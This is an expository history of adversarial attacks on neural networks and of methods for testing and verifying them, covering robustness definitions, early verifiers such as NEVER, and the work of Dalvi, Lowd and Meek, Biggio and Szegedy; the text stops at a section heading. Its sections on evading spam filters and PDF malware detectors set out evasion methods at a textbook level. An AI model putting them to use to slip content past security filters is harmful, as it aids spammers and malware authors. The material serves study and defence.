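# The first attacks on deep neural networks, and the first methods for testing and verifying them

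## What an attack, a test and a proof can each show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, and the model assigns the original and the altered version to different classes even though they look the same to a person. In 2013 and 2014, researchers first made such inputs for deep neural networks, the many-layered models that had recently become the dominant method for image recognition. Over the next few years, others developed systematic ways to test these networks and to prove mathematically that a network behaves as it should on a whole region of inputs. Some were responding to the attacks, and some were continuing older work on aircraft and robots.

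A successful attack shows that a failure exists, while a correct proof shows that there are none within a stated region. Passing a test shows less than people tend to assume.

### From an input to a class

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a class. For an image, the numbers are pixel values, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) scales to between 0 and 1. The numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, sums the results, adds a constant called a bias to get a number z, and applies a simple nonlinear function to z. One of the most popular of these functions is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is positive, so that it outputs z, and inactive otherwise, when it outputs 0. The last layer produces one score per class,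 and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

Without ReLUs, the network's layers would reduce to a single linear formula, and there would be very little to prove. Each ReLU adds a place where one linear formula changes to another, and a large network has an enormous number of combinations of active and inactive units.

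Two ReLUs are enough to show most of the difficulties. Call the following the example network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

$$h_1 = \max(0, z_1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, z_2)$$

$$s = h_1 - h_2$$

The answer is class A if s is above 0 and class B otherwise. We can read h₁ as the score for A and h₂ as the score for B, so s is A's lead over B. Verification methods often combine scores into differences like this for convenience; *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) does it by adding a layer to the network. The first layer here is the same as in the worked example in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), but that example's network also has a second hidden layer and two outputs.

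At the point (1, 0.5), z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is 0.5. Both ReLUs are active, s = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the class is A.

The gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input value changes. At (1, 0.5), both ReLUs are active and the formula simplifies to s = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. The gradient there is (0, 2), so a small change to x₁ leaves s unchanged, and raising x₂ by 0.01 raises s by 0.02. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights for fixed inputs. Many attacks instead keep the weights fixed and change the input in the direction that most lowers the correct class's score. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs.

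A gradient, though, describes the function only near the point where it is computed. The formula 2x₂ holds only while x₁ is larger than x₂. At (0.7, 0.8), z₂ is −0.1, so the second ReLU is inactive, s equals x₁ + x₂, and the gradient is (1, 1). Extrapolating from the gradient at (1, 0.5) therefore uses the wrong formula past the kink at x₁ = x₂.

### What counts as a small change

The change added to an input is the perturbation, and a norm measures its size. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The max norm is the largest change to any one input value:

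$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The perturbation (0.3, 0.3) has a max norm of 0.3 and an L2 norm of about 0.42. The points within 0.3 of (1, 0.5) fill a square in the max norm and a disc inside that square in the L2 norm.

The choice of norm hardly matters in two dimensions, but it matters a good deal for an image. If every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image shifts by 0.01, the change has a max norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 1. If a single pixel flips from black to white instead, the L2 norm is still 1, but the max norm rises to 1, a hundred times larger. Neither norm measures what a person would notice. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard-camera picture in which turning one pixel green changes a network's answer from red traffic light to green. A driver would call that change negligible, but it may be large in the max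 norm.

With a norm and a distance ε in hand, one can write down the property that most of this literature tries to break or to prove. A network is locally robust at x if

$$\forall x' :\ \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

that is, if every input within distance ε of x receives the same class as x. The details vary between authors. Kwiatkowska and Zhang put the true label on the right-hand side, so a network that misclassifies x fails at once; under the formula above, a network that is wrong about x and wrong in the same way all around it passes. The order of the quantifiers matters as well. Huang and colleagues print a version in which every input in the region has some label with the top score, which is true of any network whatever. Their accompanying prose has the intended meaning, one label for the whole region.

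The largest ε for which the property holds is the maximal safe radius of x. An adversarial example at distance d shows that the radius is no larger than d, and a proof of local robustness at distance ε shows that it is at least ε. There is usually a gap between the smallest d found and the largest ε proved, and nobody knows where in that gap the radius lies.

Huang and colleagues define an adversarial example partly by human judgement, since a person would give both inputs the same class and the network does not. The formula replaces that judgement with a small distance between the inputs, which a computer can check but which is sometimes a poor substitute.

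### Testing and verification

The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to run it on examples held back from training and count the mistakes. This test gives a reasonable estimate of how often the model will err on similar data. But Mądry and Kolter point out in their tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, that the data a model receives in use do not come from the distribution it was trained on. An attacker makes this mismatch as bad as possible by choosing the input.

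The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra explained in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) why more testing is not enough to rule out errors. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that tests can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. Images allow far more cases. If each pixel in a 28-by-28 greyscale picture can stay as it is or move one grey level up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, roughly 10³⁷⁴, and a person would call them all identical.

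Dijkstra's remedy was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. In a neural network, that structure is the weights and the ReLUs, which are all available to the model's owner.

In June 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot, who had both published attacks of their own, applied the same distinction to machine learning in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. They define testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as making a convincing case that it will behave properly across a very wide range of situations. Their main point is that testing, however extensive, gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failure, while security requires an upper bound. If testing finds n such inputs, the engineer knows that at least n exist but cannot conclude that there are no more.

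An attack can serve as a test if we use it to perturb every image in a test set and report the accuracy that remains. This is much harsher than ordinary testing, but the result applies only to the attack used. As Goodfellow and Papernot note, a model that withstands a gradient-based attack that takes little compute may fail against one that uses more compute to search harder.

They treated the choice of inputs as separate from the choice between testing and verifying. Statistical learning theory, for instance, already offers something like verification for ordinary inputs, in the form of a guarantee that the error rate on fresh data is unlikely to exceed some threshold. These guarantees are so conservative that engineers seldom use them, and they cover only data drawn from the same source as the training set. Security requires verification on inputs that an attacker has crafted. Of that combination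 they wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." They reviewed three verification systems and judged such work to be in its infancy. They thought that testing was, for the moment, good enough to expose the flaws of existing models, because those models broke so easily, but that the need for proofs would become pressing once defences improved.

The post ends by recommending CleverHans, a library of standard attacks and defences, for the sensible reason that a defence can look strong merely because its inventor coded the attack badly. But the post goes too far in claiming that if a defence keeps high accuracy against a CleverHans attack, "the test conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By the post's own earlier reasoning, the test shows only that the defence survived that attack, properly implemented. Using a shared library removes weak implementation as a source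 of error, but the result is still only a lower bound.

Goodfellow and Papernot also saw two limits in what the verifiers of the day were proving, which was always local robustness around some known point. One is that nobody can list in advance all the inputs near which a classifier should be steady, since that would include every photograph people will ever take. This limit has been hard to remove. Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which local robustness is proved. Each proof is valid, but the test inputs are only a sample, so using that share to predict how the model will do on future photographs is a statistical inference.

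The other limit is that a proof covers only a small neighbourhood of an input. Researchers use small norm balls because people agree that everything inside a small enough ball belongs to the same class. The region where the class should stay constant is presumably larger, with an irregular shape that no one knows how to specify. For example, rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by a lot, which puts the rotated picture outside the ball, where the proof does not apply. A faster verifier would not solve this problem, because the difficulty lies partly in the specification.

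They also raised the gloomier possibility that no verification system will ever exist, because no model will ever be both fully robust and accurate. But a verifier could exist even if no network ever passed it, since it can work perfectly well on a fragile network by returning a counterexample. They left open whether a theoretical barrier prevents models from being both robust and accurate. They noted that the "no free lunch" theorem, the best-known impossibility result about learning, averages over all conceivable datasets, including ones in which a tiny change to the input really should change the class.

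### Sound and complete

A verifier takes a network and a property and returns one of three answers, which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) labels "holds", "violated" and "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. Another survey, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms.

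Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Completeness alone is also easy under the looser definition that Szász and colleagues use, which only requires a verifier to answer "true" whenever the property is true. A program that always answers "true" meets this definition. They note that an ordinary search for adversarial examples, set to report "true" when it finds none, is also complete but unsound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. This excludes such a search, because failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Usage differs enough that readers have to check which definition an author is using.

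Designers give up completeness for speed, but they rarely give up soundness on purpose, because a proof that might be wrong has little value. A fast verifier computes a set of outputs that is larger and simpler than the exact set a region of inputs can produce, but certain to contain it. If the larger set lies entirely within the right class, so do the true outputs. If part of it lies outside, some true outputs may lie outside too, or the approximation may have added that part. Suppose the lowest score anywhere in a region is 0.1, but the verifier can guarantee only that the score stays above −0.5. The score is then always above 0, but this verifier cannot confirm it.

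A counterexample is also usually easier for an outsider to check than a proof. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of f(x) = x and the false claim that every x within 0.1 of 1 gives an output of at least 1. Anyone can check the counterexample x = 0.99 by running the function once. An answer of "holds" usually has no such quick check, so an outsider has to trust the verifier's code. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of problems for testing verifiers, notes that a method can be sound on paper while its implementation has bugs. Such a bug comes to light when someone finds a counterexample to a property that the verifier has declared proved.

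Even a flawless proof is about a mathematical function, while a computer runs a rounded version of that function. Szász and colleagues give a simple example. In double-precision arithmetic, rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Hardware that adds in a different order can therefore compute a different score from the same weights, so a proof about exact arithmetic does not necessarily hold for the rounded computation.

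For the example network the arithmetic is small enough to do exactly. The point (1, 0.5) has s = 1 and class A. Does class A hold for every input within 0.3 of it in the max norm? In symbols, is

$$s(x_1, x_2) > 0 \quad \text{for all } x_1 \in [0.7,\, 1.3],\ x_2 \in [0.2,\, 0.8]\,?$$

The square contains infinitely many points, and the second ReLU is active on part of it and inactive on the rest. An attack that found a single point with s at or below 0 would disprove the claim that s is above 0 everywhere in the square. Sampling a million points and finding s above 0 at each would not prove the claim, but an answer of "holds" from a sound verifier would. If an incomplete verifier answered "unknown", the question would stay open and a more precise method would be needed.

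## 2001 to 2013: proofs for small networks and attacks on spam and malware filters

Years before anyone attacked a deep network, engineers were trying to prove facts about neural networks, and spammers were evading machine-learned filters. People who wanted to use a neural network in an aircraft or a robot needed assurance that it would never give a dangerous output, whether or not anybody was trying to provoke one. Spam filter operators, by contrast, faced opponents who rewrote their messages each time the filter improved.

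### Proving that an output stays in range

In the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) trace attempts at rigorous verification back to Zakrzewski in 2001 and Pullum and colleagues in 2007, and say that avionics motivated most of this early work. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella presented a tool called NEVER (Neural networks Verifier) in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. To their knowledge, nobody had formally verified this kind of machine learning before. They later co-wrote the 2018 survey, which credits the avionics work with the first attempts and calls their 2010 paper seminal.

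NEVER checks one property:

$$\forall x \in I:\ \nu(x) \in [l, h]$$

Here ν is the network, I is the box of all acceptable inputs, and l and h are safety limits on a single numerical output, such as the reach of an industrial arm or the dose of a drug. This property covers the network's whole operating range, whereas local robustness, which has the same logical form, covers only a small ball around one input. Covering the whole range avoids having to list every input near which a model's output should be stable, a problem Goodfellow and Papernot later raised. This works because a robot's reach must stay within the same limits for every input, whereas the correct label for a photograph depends on the photograph.

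The networks had one hidden layer, and their units used the logistic sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The exponential makes verification difficult because the logical theories that handle such functions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question in them. Pulina and Tacchella therefore replaced the curve with a staircase of boxes.

The sigmoid is steepest at z = 0, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over any interval of length p. The method divides the z-axis into cells of width p and encloses the curve over each cell in a box of height p/4, whose lower left corner lies on the curve. With p = 0.5, every box is 0.125 high. Between z = 0 and z = 0.5, the fit is tight: the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.622, and the box runs from 0.5 to 0.625. Between z = 1 and z = 1.5, the fit is looser, because the curve reaches only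 0.818 while the box extends to 0.856. The boxes are a relaxation, a looser constraint that still contains every true behaviour, so the method is sound.

NEVER writes the boxed network as a combination of linear constraints, adds the requirement that the output leave [l, h], and passes the result to the solver HySAT. If the constraints cannot all hold together, the network is safe. Otherwise HySAT returns a small box of inputs that appears to break the limits, and NEVER runs the real network on the midpoint of that box. If the output falls outside [l, h], the midpoint is a genuine counterexample and the search ends. If not, the violation may exist only in the boxed network, so NEVER divides p by a fixed rate, 1.1 in the experiments, and starts again with slightly narrower boxes.

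Counterexample-guided refinement, an established technique in software verification, uses a false alarm to decide where to add precision. Pulina and Tacchella called their version counterexample-triggered because NEVER uses a false alarm only as a trigger to add precision, and narrows the boxes everywhere. The loop is also not guaranteed to end, because if the network's true maximum is exactly h, the boxes will generally overshoot it however small p becomes.

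### The robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella's case study was a PUMA 500, an industrial arm with six joints. Their network had three hidden units and predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis from the six joint angles. They trained it on 141 simulated examples, all with the tip within 0.35 m of the centre, and wanted to prove that its prediction would never leave that range.

The network was good by ordinary standards. When it was trained repeatedly with one example left out and then tested on that example, its typical error was 0.024 m and its worst was 0.123 m. But for each of the ranges ±0.35 m, ±0.45 m and ±0.55 m, NEVER found joint angles that pushed the prediction outside it. The tightest range it could prove was ±0.575 m, about 64 per cent wider than the target of ±0.35 m. Each of these checks took less than seven seconds. The two on either side of the true limit took the most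 rounds, twelve for ±0.55 m and eleven for ±0.575 m, while ±0.6 m took only one.

NEVER's false alarms were also useful for improving the network. In one, the network predicted 0.484 m for a set of joint angles. This was within ±0.575 m, so it did not violate the property under test, but the tip was at 0.17 m in the simulator. Pulina and Tacchella added these joint angles, with the simulator's answer, to the training data and retrained the network. NEVER could then prove that the network's output stayed within ±0.4 m. For comparison, they trained ten networks with one randomly chosen extra example each, and the tightest ranges NEVER could prove for those were between ±0.47 m and ±0.6 m. After a second round, it could prove ±0.355 m for the repaired network and ±0.4 m to ±0.56 m for the new comparison networks.

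People usually train a network because they have no exact formula for the right answer, so they often won't have a simulator. The automated version of the repair therefore labels each false alarm with the network's own output. It improved the bound from ±0.575 m to ±0.45 m, but the reasoning behind it is shaky. For the joint angles above, it would have added 0.484 m to the training data as the correct answer, when the simulator gave 0.17 m. Pulina and Tacchella admitted that they had no precise theoretical explanation for why repair worked, and that after retraining with one more example, NEVER sometimes could no longer prove a bound it had proved before. Their evidence also comes from a single case study.

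### Why the method could not grow

To measure how much computation greater precision requires, Pulina and Tacchella repeatedly checked whether the output stays within ±0.65 m, using narrower boxes each time. This was easy to prove, and the widest boxes were already enough.

| Box width p | Variables | Clauses | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
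| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

The first tenfold gain in precision made the solver more than 200 times slower, and the second made it more than 3,000 times slower again. It was therefore better to start with wide boxes and narrow them only as needed. Checking the original network never required a box width p much below 0.18.

That way out would not have worked for a bigger network, because the solver has to consider which cell each hidden unit is in. Suppose the input to each unit ranges over an interval of length 10, which makes 20 cells at p = 0.5. Three units then have 20³ = 8,000 combinations, and at p = 0.005 they have 8 billion. With 100 units there are about 10¹³⁰ combinations even at p = 0.5. A good solver rules out most combinations in bulk, but their number grows exponentially with the number of units.

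More units also demand narrower boxes. For any single input, the boxed network's output is an interval of width

$$\frac{p}{4}\left(|c_1| + |c_2| + \dots + |c_m|\right)$$

where the c's are the weights from the m hidden units to the output. If the weights stay about the same size, a network with 300 hidden units has a hundred times the slack of one with three, and p must be a hundred times smaller to compensate. In a deep network, the slack from each layer would also feed into the next. Image classifiers, with their many layers and thousands of inputs, were far out of reach. ReLUs would have removed the need for boxes, but not the growth in combinations.

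### The cheapest disguise for a spam message

Spam filters of the early 2000s were mostly naive Bayes classifiers. Such a filter gives each word a weight based on how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Spammers soon learned to add words typical of legitimate mail and to put punctuation inside words typical of spam.

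Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message has a cost W for the spammer, and the gap is the amount by which the message's score exceeds the threshold. The spammer's problem is then

$$\min_{x'}\ W(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{score}(x) - \mathrm{score}(x') \ge \mathrm{gap}(x)$$

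The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, because the problem includes the knapsack problem (packing the most value into a limited weight) as a special case. But rounding the scores to a grid allows a fast approximate solution.

The experiments used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. At the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the filter missed 408.

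Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for such attacks by estimating the probability that each incoming message is disguised spam. It missed 93 spam messages when spammers added words, one fewer than the original filter had missed with no attack, and 164 when they used synonyms. These figures depend on the generous assumption that each side knew all the other's costs and that the filter knew exactly how the spammer would choose. When both sides kept adapting, they settled into a cycle in which innocent words that spammers overused became signs of spam, the spammers dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again.

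Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker knows some of the words the filter uses but not their weights, and can only send messages to a test account and see which ones get through. This is now called a black-box attack. The attacker starts with a spam message that the filter blocks and a legitimate one that it lets through, and tries to get the spam through by changing as few words as possible.

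Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from a legitimate message, which it treats as the spam with many changes. It tries to undo each change, and then to replace any two changes with a single new one, keeping a step only if the filter still lets the message through. Lowd and Meek proved that when no such step remains, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would have to contribute more to getting past the filter than two of the current ones combined, and the algorithm would have found that swap. The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the filter. When features are simply present or absent, even working out whether a given feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, but finding a near-optimal disguise takes only a polynomial number of queries.

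They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. In more than half of the runs, the disguise changed at most 17 per cent more words than the minimum needed, and in the worst run it changed 50 per cent more. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, a typical disguise changed 23 words for the naive Bayes filter and 10 for the other. These figures exclude the 16.3 per cent of runs against naive Bayes, and 27.6 per cent against the other filter, in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered. The median attack on naive Bayes needed 261,000 test messages with the full dictionary and about 25,000 with a list of 1,000 common words, although Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, not to save queries.

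The attack depended on feedback from the filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a companion paper in which Lowd and Meek added random or common words to spam without querying the filter, and found this ineffective against naive Bayes.

### Following the gradient past a malware detector

All these attacks targeted linear classifiers, which add up fixed weights, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files, and they suspected that the detector's nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, reply that the attack suited linear classifiers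 and was too simple for this detector.

A better attack came the same year, with Šrndić and Laskov among its authors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, assumed a classifier with a score g that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x}\ g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

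The attacker has a fixed budget of changes and uses it to make the input look as legitimate as possible. Biggio and colleagues reasoned that a defender could easily stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction in which g falls fastest, returns to the edge of the permitted region if the step went outside it, and repeats until g stops falling. On the example network, with class A as the malicious class and s as the score, the gradient at (1, 0.5) is (0, 2), so the attack lowers only x₂. A budget of 0.3 takes the input to (1, 0.2), where s is 0.4 and the class is still A. A budget of 0.5 takes it to (1, 0), where the class is B.

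A score can be unreliable in regions where the classifier saw no training data, and the descent may wander into one of these or stall where g is flat. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term that rewards closeness to known legitimate examples:

$$\min_{x}\ g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The xᵢ are n legitimate examples. The function k is largest when x is close to xᵢ, h sets how quickly k falls as x moves away, and λ sets the strength of this "mimicry".

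They attacked PDF detectors that count keywords in a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts, by adding up to a set number of keywords. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The detectors were linear SVMs, nonlinear SVMs and neural networks with one hidden layer, each with its threshold set to flag 0.5 per cent of harmless files.

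Linear SVMs almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords. Nonlinear SVMs withstood more, and the neural networks seemed much more robust than either. But Biggio and colleagues traced this to the networks' score, which is almost flat far from the boundary, so the descent could not start for many files. Evasion became much more successful when mimicry supplied a direction.

In a second set of experiments, the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not the trained model or its training data. The attacker collected 100 files, labelled them with the target detector's outputs, trained a substitute classifier on them and attacked the substitute. Without mimicry, the resulting files evaded the target detector only slightly less often than in the white-box attack. This was an early case of transfer, where inputs made to fool one model also fool another.

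The paper also includes a small demonstration on images, in which the attack turns a handwritten 3 into an image that a linear SVM classifies as a 7. The attack could change the image's 784 pixels by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, and it was not designed to hide the change from people. Without mimicry the result looked only faintly like a 7, and with mimicry it looked like a blend of the two digits.

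### When the field began

Biggio and Roli date adversarial machine learning from the 2004 spam paper. Many later papers give 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues' work on deep image classifiers drew wide attention, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. They point to a 2006 taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, a 2007 workshop, and an annual workshop on AI and security that held its tenth edition in 2017. In their view, researchers on deep networks rediscovered much that was already known, including attacks through a substitute model and gradient steps that return to a permitted region.

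Biggio and Roli are defending the priority of their own work, and they overstate it in one place. They credit the 2013 paper with the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear models, but its digit experiment used a linear SVM, and all its nonlinear results were on PDF files. This error does not affect their main claim, because about a decade before 2014, Dalvi and colleagues had posed the problem of finding the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision, and Lowd and Meek had solved a version of it using only queries.

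They also complain that work on deep networks led people to look for the smallest possible perturbation. They argue that a real attacker would use the whole perturbation budget to make the model confidently wrong, so a security test should plot accuracy as the budget grows. That is good advice for testing, but the search for the smallest change did not come from deep learning. Both spam papers look for the smallest change that will disguise a message, because the message still has to sell something.

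The spam and malware results had not prepared people for the finding about images. A doctored email contains extra words that anyone can see, and a doctored PDF only has to keep its malicious code working. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks had learned and expected that changing a network's answer would take visible changes to the object or its background, but they found changes that were almost imperceptible.

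The 2010 paper on NEVER cites no work on spam, and the 2013 paper on evasion cites no work on verifying networks. Leofante and colleagues write that the attacks on deep networks gave new energy to the older effort to verify neural networks.

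## 2013 to 2014: the first attacks on deep networks

Until about 2013, image classifiers got so many ordinary photographs wrong that few researchers cared how the classifiers handled doctored ones. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives this as the reason deep-learning researchers came to the problem late. He coined the term "adversarial examples" while co-writing the paper that drew their attention to it. He has an e-mail from 2012 about that work, so it overlapped with the attacks on PDF detectors that Biggio and colleagues published in 2013.

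In that paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned the rarely stated assumption that if a network classifies a photograph correctly, it will also correctly classify any almost identical image. For every network and every image they tried, they found a counterexample that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

### The smallest change that yields a chosen label

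Let x be an image with m pixel values, f(x) the class the network gives it, and l any other class the attacker chooses. The attacker wants the smallest perturbation r that produces l:

$$\min_r\ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

This resembles the spammer's problem of finding the cheapest disguise. The last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range.

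The class f(x) jumps from one value to another, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore moved the demand for class l into the quantity to minimise:

$$\min_r\ c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The loss, which training normally minimises, is small when the network is confident in l. One term favours inputs close to the original, the other favours inputs classified as l, and the constant c sets the balance. For a given c, they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves and keeps every variable within its permitted range.

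They then searched over c. If c is large, the minimization leaves the image almost unchanged, and the class stays the same. If c is small, the class changes, but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The paper describes a search for the smallest c that succeeds, but since c multiplies the perturbation's size, the smallest perturbation should come from the largest c that succeeds. The method would find the smallest perturbation exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). A network's loss is not convex, so the method gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation.

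On the example network, we can find by hand that the closest point of class B to (1, 0.5) is (1, 0), at a distance of 0.5.

The best-known results came from AlexNet, a convolutional network for classifying photographs from ImageNet, which contains over a million in 1,000 classes. The average distortion across 64 images was 0.0065. If the paper measured distortion as it did in its experiments on digits, as the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical change was under two grey levels out of 255. AlexNet labelled all the printed examples "ostrich", and Szegedy and colleagues say they picked these examples strictly at random.

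Random changes to an image cause almost no errors when they are the same size as adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.058 made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same images, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5 per cent. In another comparison, noise of size 1 made the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51 per cent.

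A linear classifier with no hidden layer was about as easy to fool, which suggests that depth was not the cause. Fooling it took an average distortion of 0.062. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised this to 0.14, but the classifier then misclassified 20 per cent of unaltered test images.

### Transfer

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the smallest perturbation that fools a network depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. They split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. They then perturbed the test images to fool A and ran all three networks on the perturbed images.

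| Test images | Error of A | Error of B (same data, other layer sizes) | Error of C (other data, same layer sizes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest perturbations that fool A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbations, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Before enlargement, the perturbations raised C's error only from 2.1 per cent to 5.9 per cent. They were the smallest that would fool A, so they moved images just past A's boundary, and another network's boundary is unlikely to lie in exactly the same place. Increasing their size from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised C's error to 43 per cent, while random noise of the same size had hardly any effect. A and C had no training images in common, so the shared weakness must come from something more general than overfitting to particular examples. An attacker who cannot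 see a network's weights can therefore attack a substitute, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF detectors, and use perturbations larger than the minimum needed to fool it.

### A guarantee from the layers' weights

The same paper contains an early proof method for deep networks, though a very crude one. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a ReLU layer, this is at most the operator norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector, because a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. If the K layers of a network φ have constants L₁ to L_K, then

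$$\|\phi(x+r) - \phi(x)\| \le L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K\, \|r\|$$

In the example network, the first layer multiplies the length of every vector by √2, and the last step, s = h₁ − h₂, multiplies it by at most √2. The product is 2, so s changes by at most twice the length of the perturbation. At (1, 0.5), s is 1, so a perturbation shorter than 0.5 cannot bring s down to 0. This certifies an L2 radius of 0.5. No larger radius is possible, because (1, 0) is an adversarial example at exactly that distance.

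The bound also shows that the class is A everywhere in the square of points within 0.3 of (1, 0.5) in the max norm. The square's corners are about 0.42 from (1, 0.5) in straight-line distance, so s stays above 0.15 throughout the square.

The certificates are much weaker for large networks. For AlexNet's five convolutional layers, Szegedy and colleagues give bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for its three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4. These multiply to about 790,000, leaving out the normalisation layers. Even if the top class led the next by 10 points, this factor would certify a radius of only about 0.000009. Changing one pixel value by a single grey level is a perturbation of length 0.004, so the certificate would not cover even the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

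Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a small product guarantees that no small attack exists, but a large product does not prove that one does. The product is how much the network would stretch its input if every layer stretched as much as it can, but the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer barely stretches. They suggested penalizing these bounds during training.

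The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014. In his slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he objected that a Lipschitz constant describes a whole function, while adversarial examples depend on what the function does near a particular image. In the example network, for instance, the gradient at (0.7, 0.8) has length 1.41, while the global Lipschitz constant is 2. Since s is 1.5 at that point, the global bound certifies a radius of 0.75, although the nearest point of class B is 0.8 away. Shalizi also wanted someone to try the attack on a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had done the year before.

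### Many small changes in the same direction

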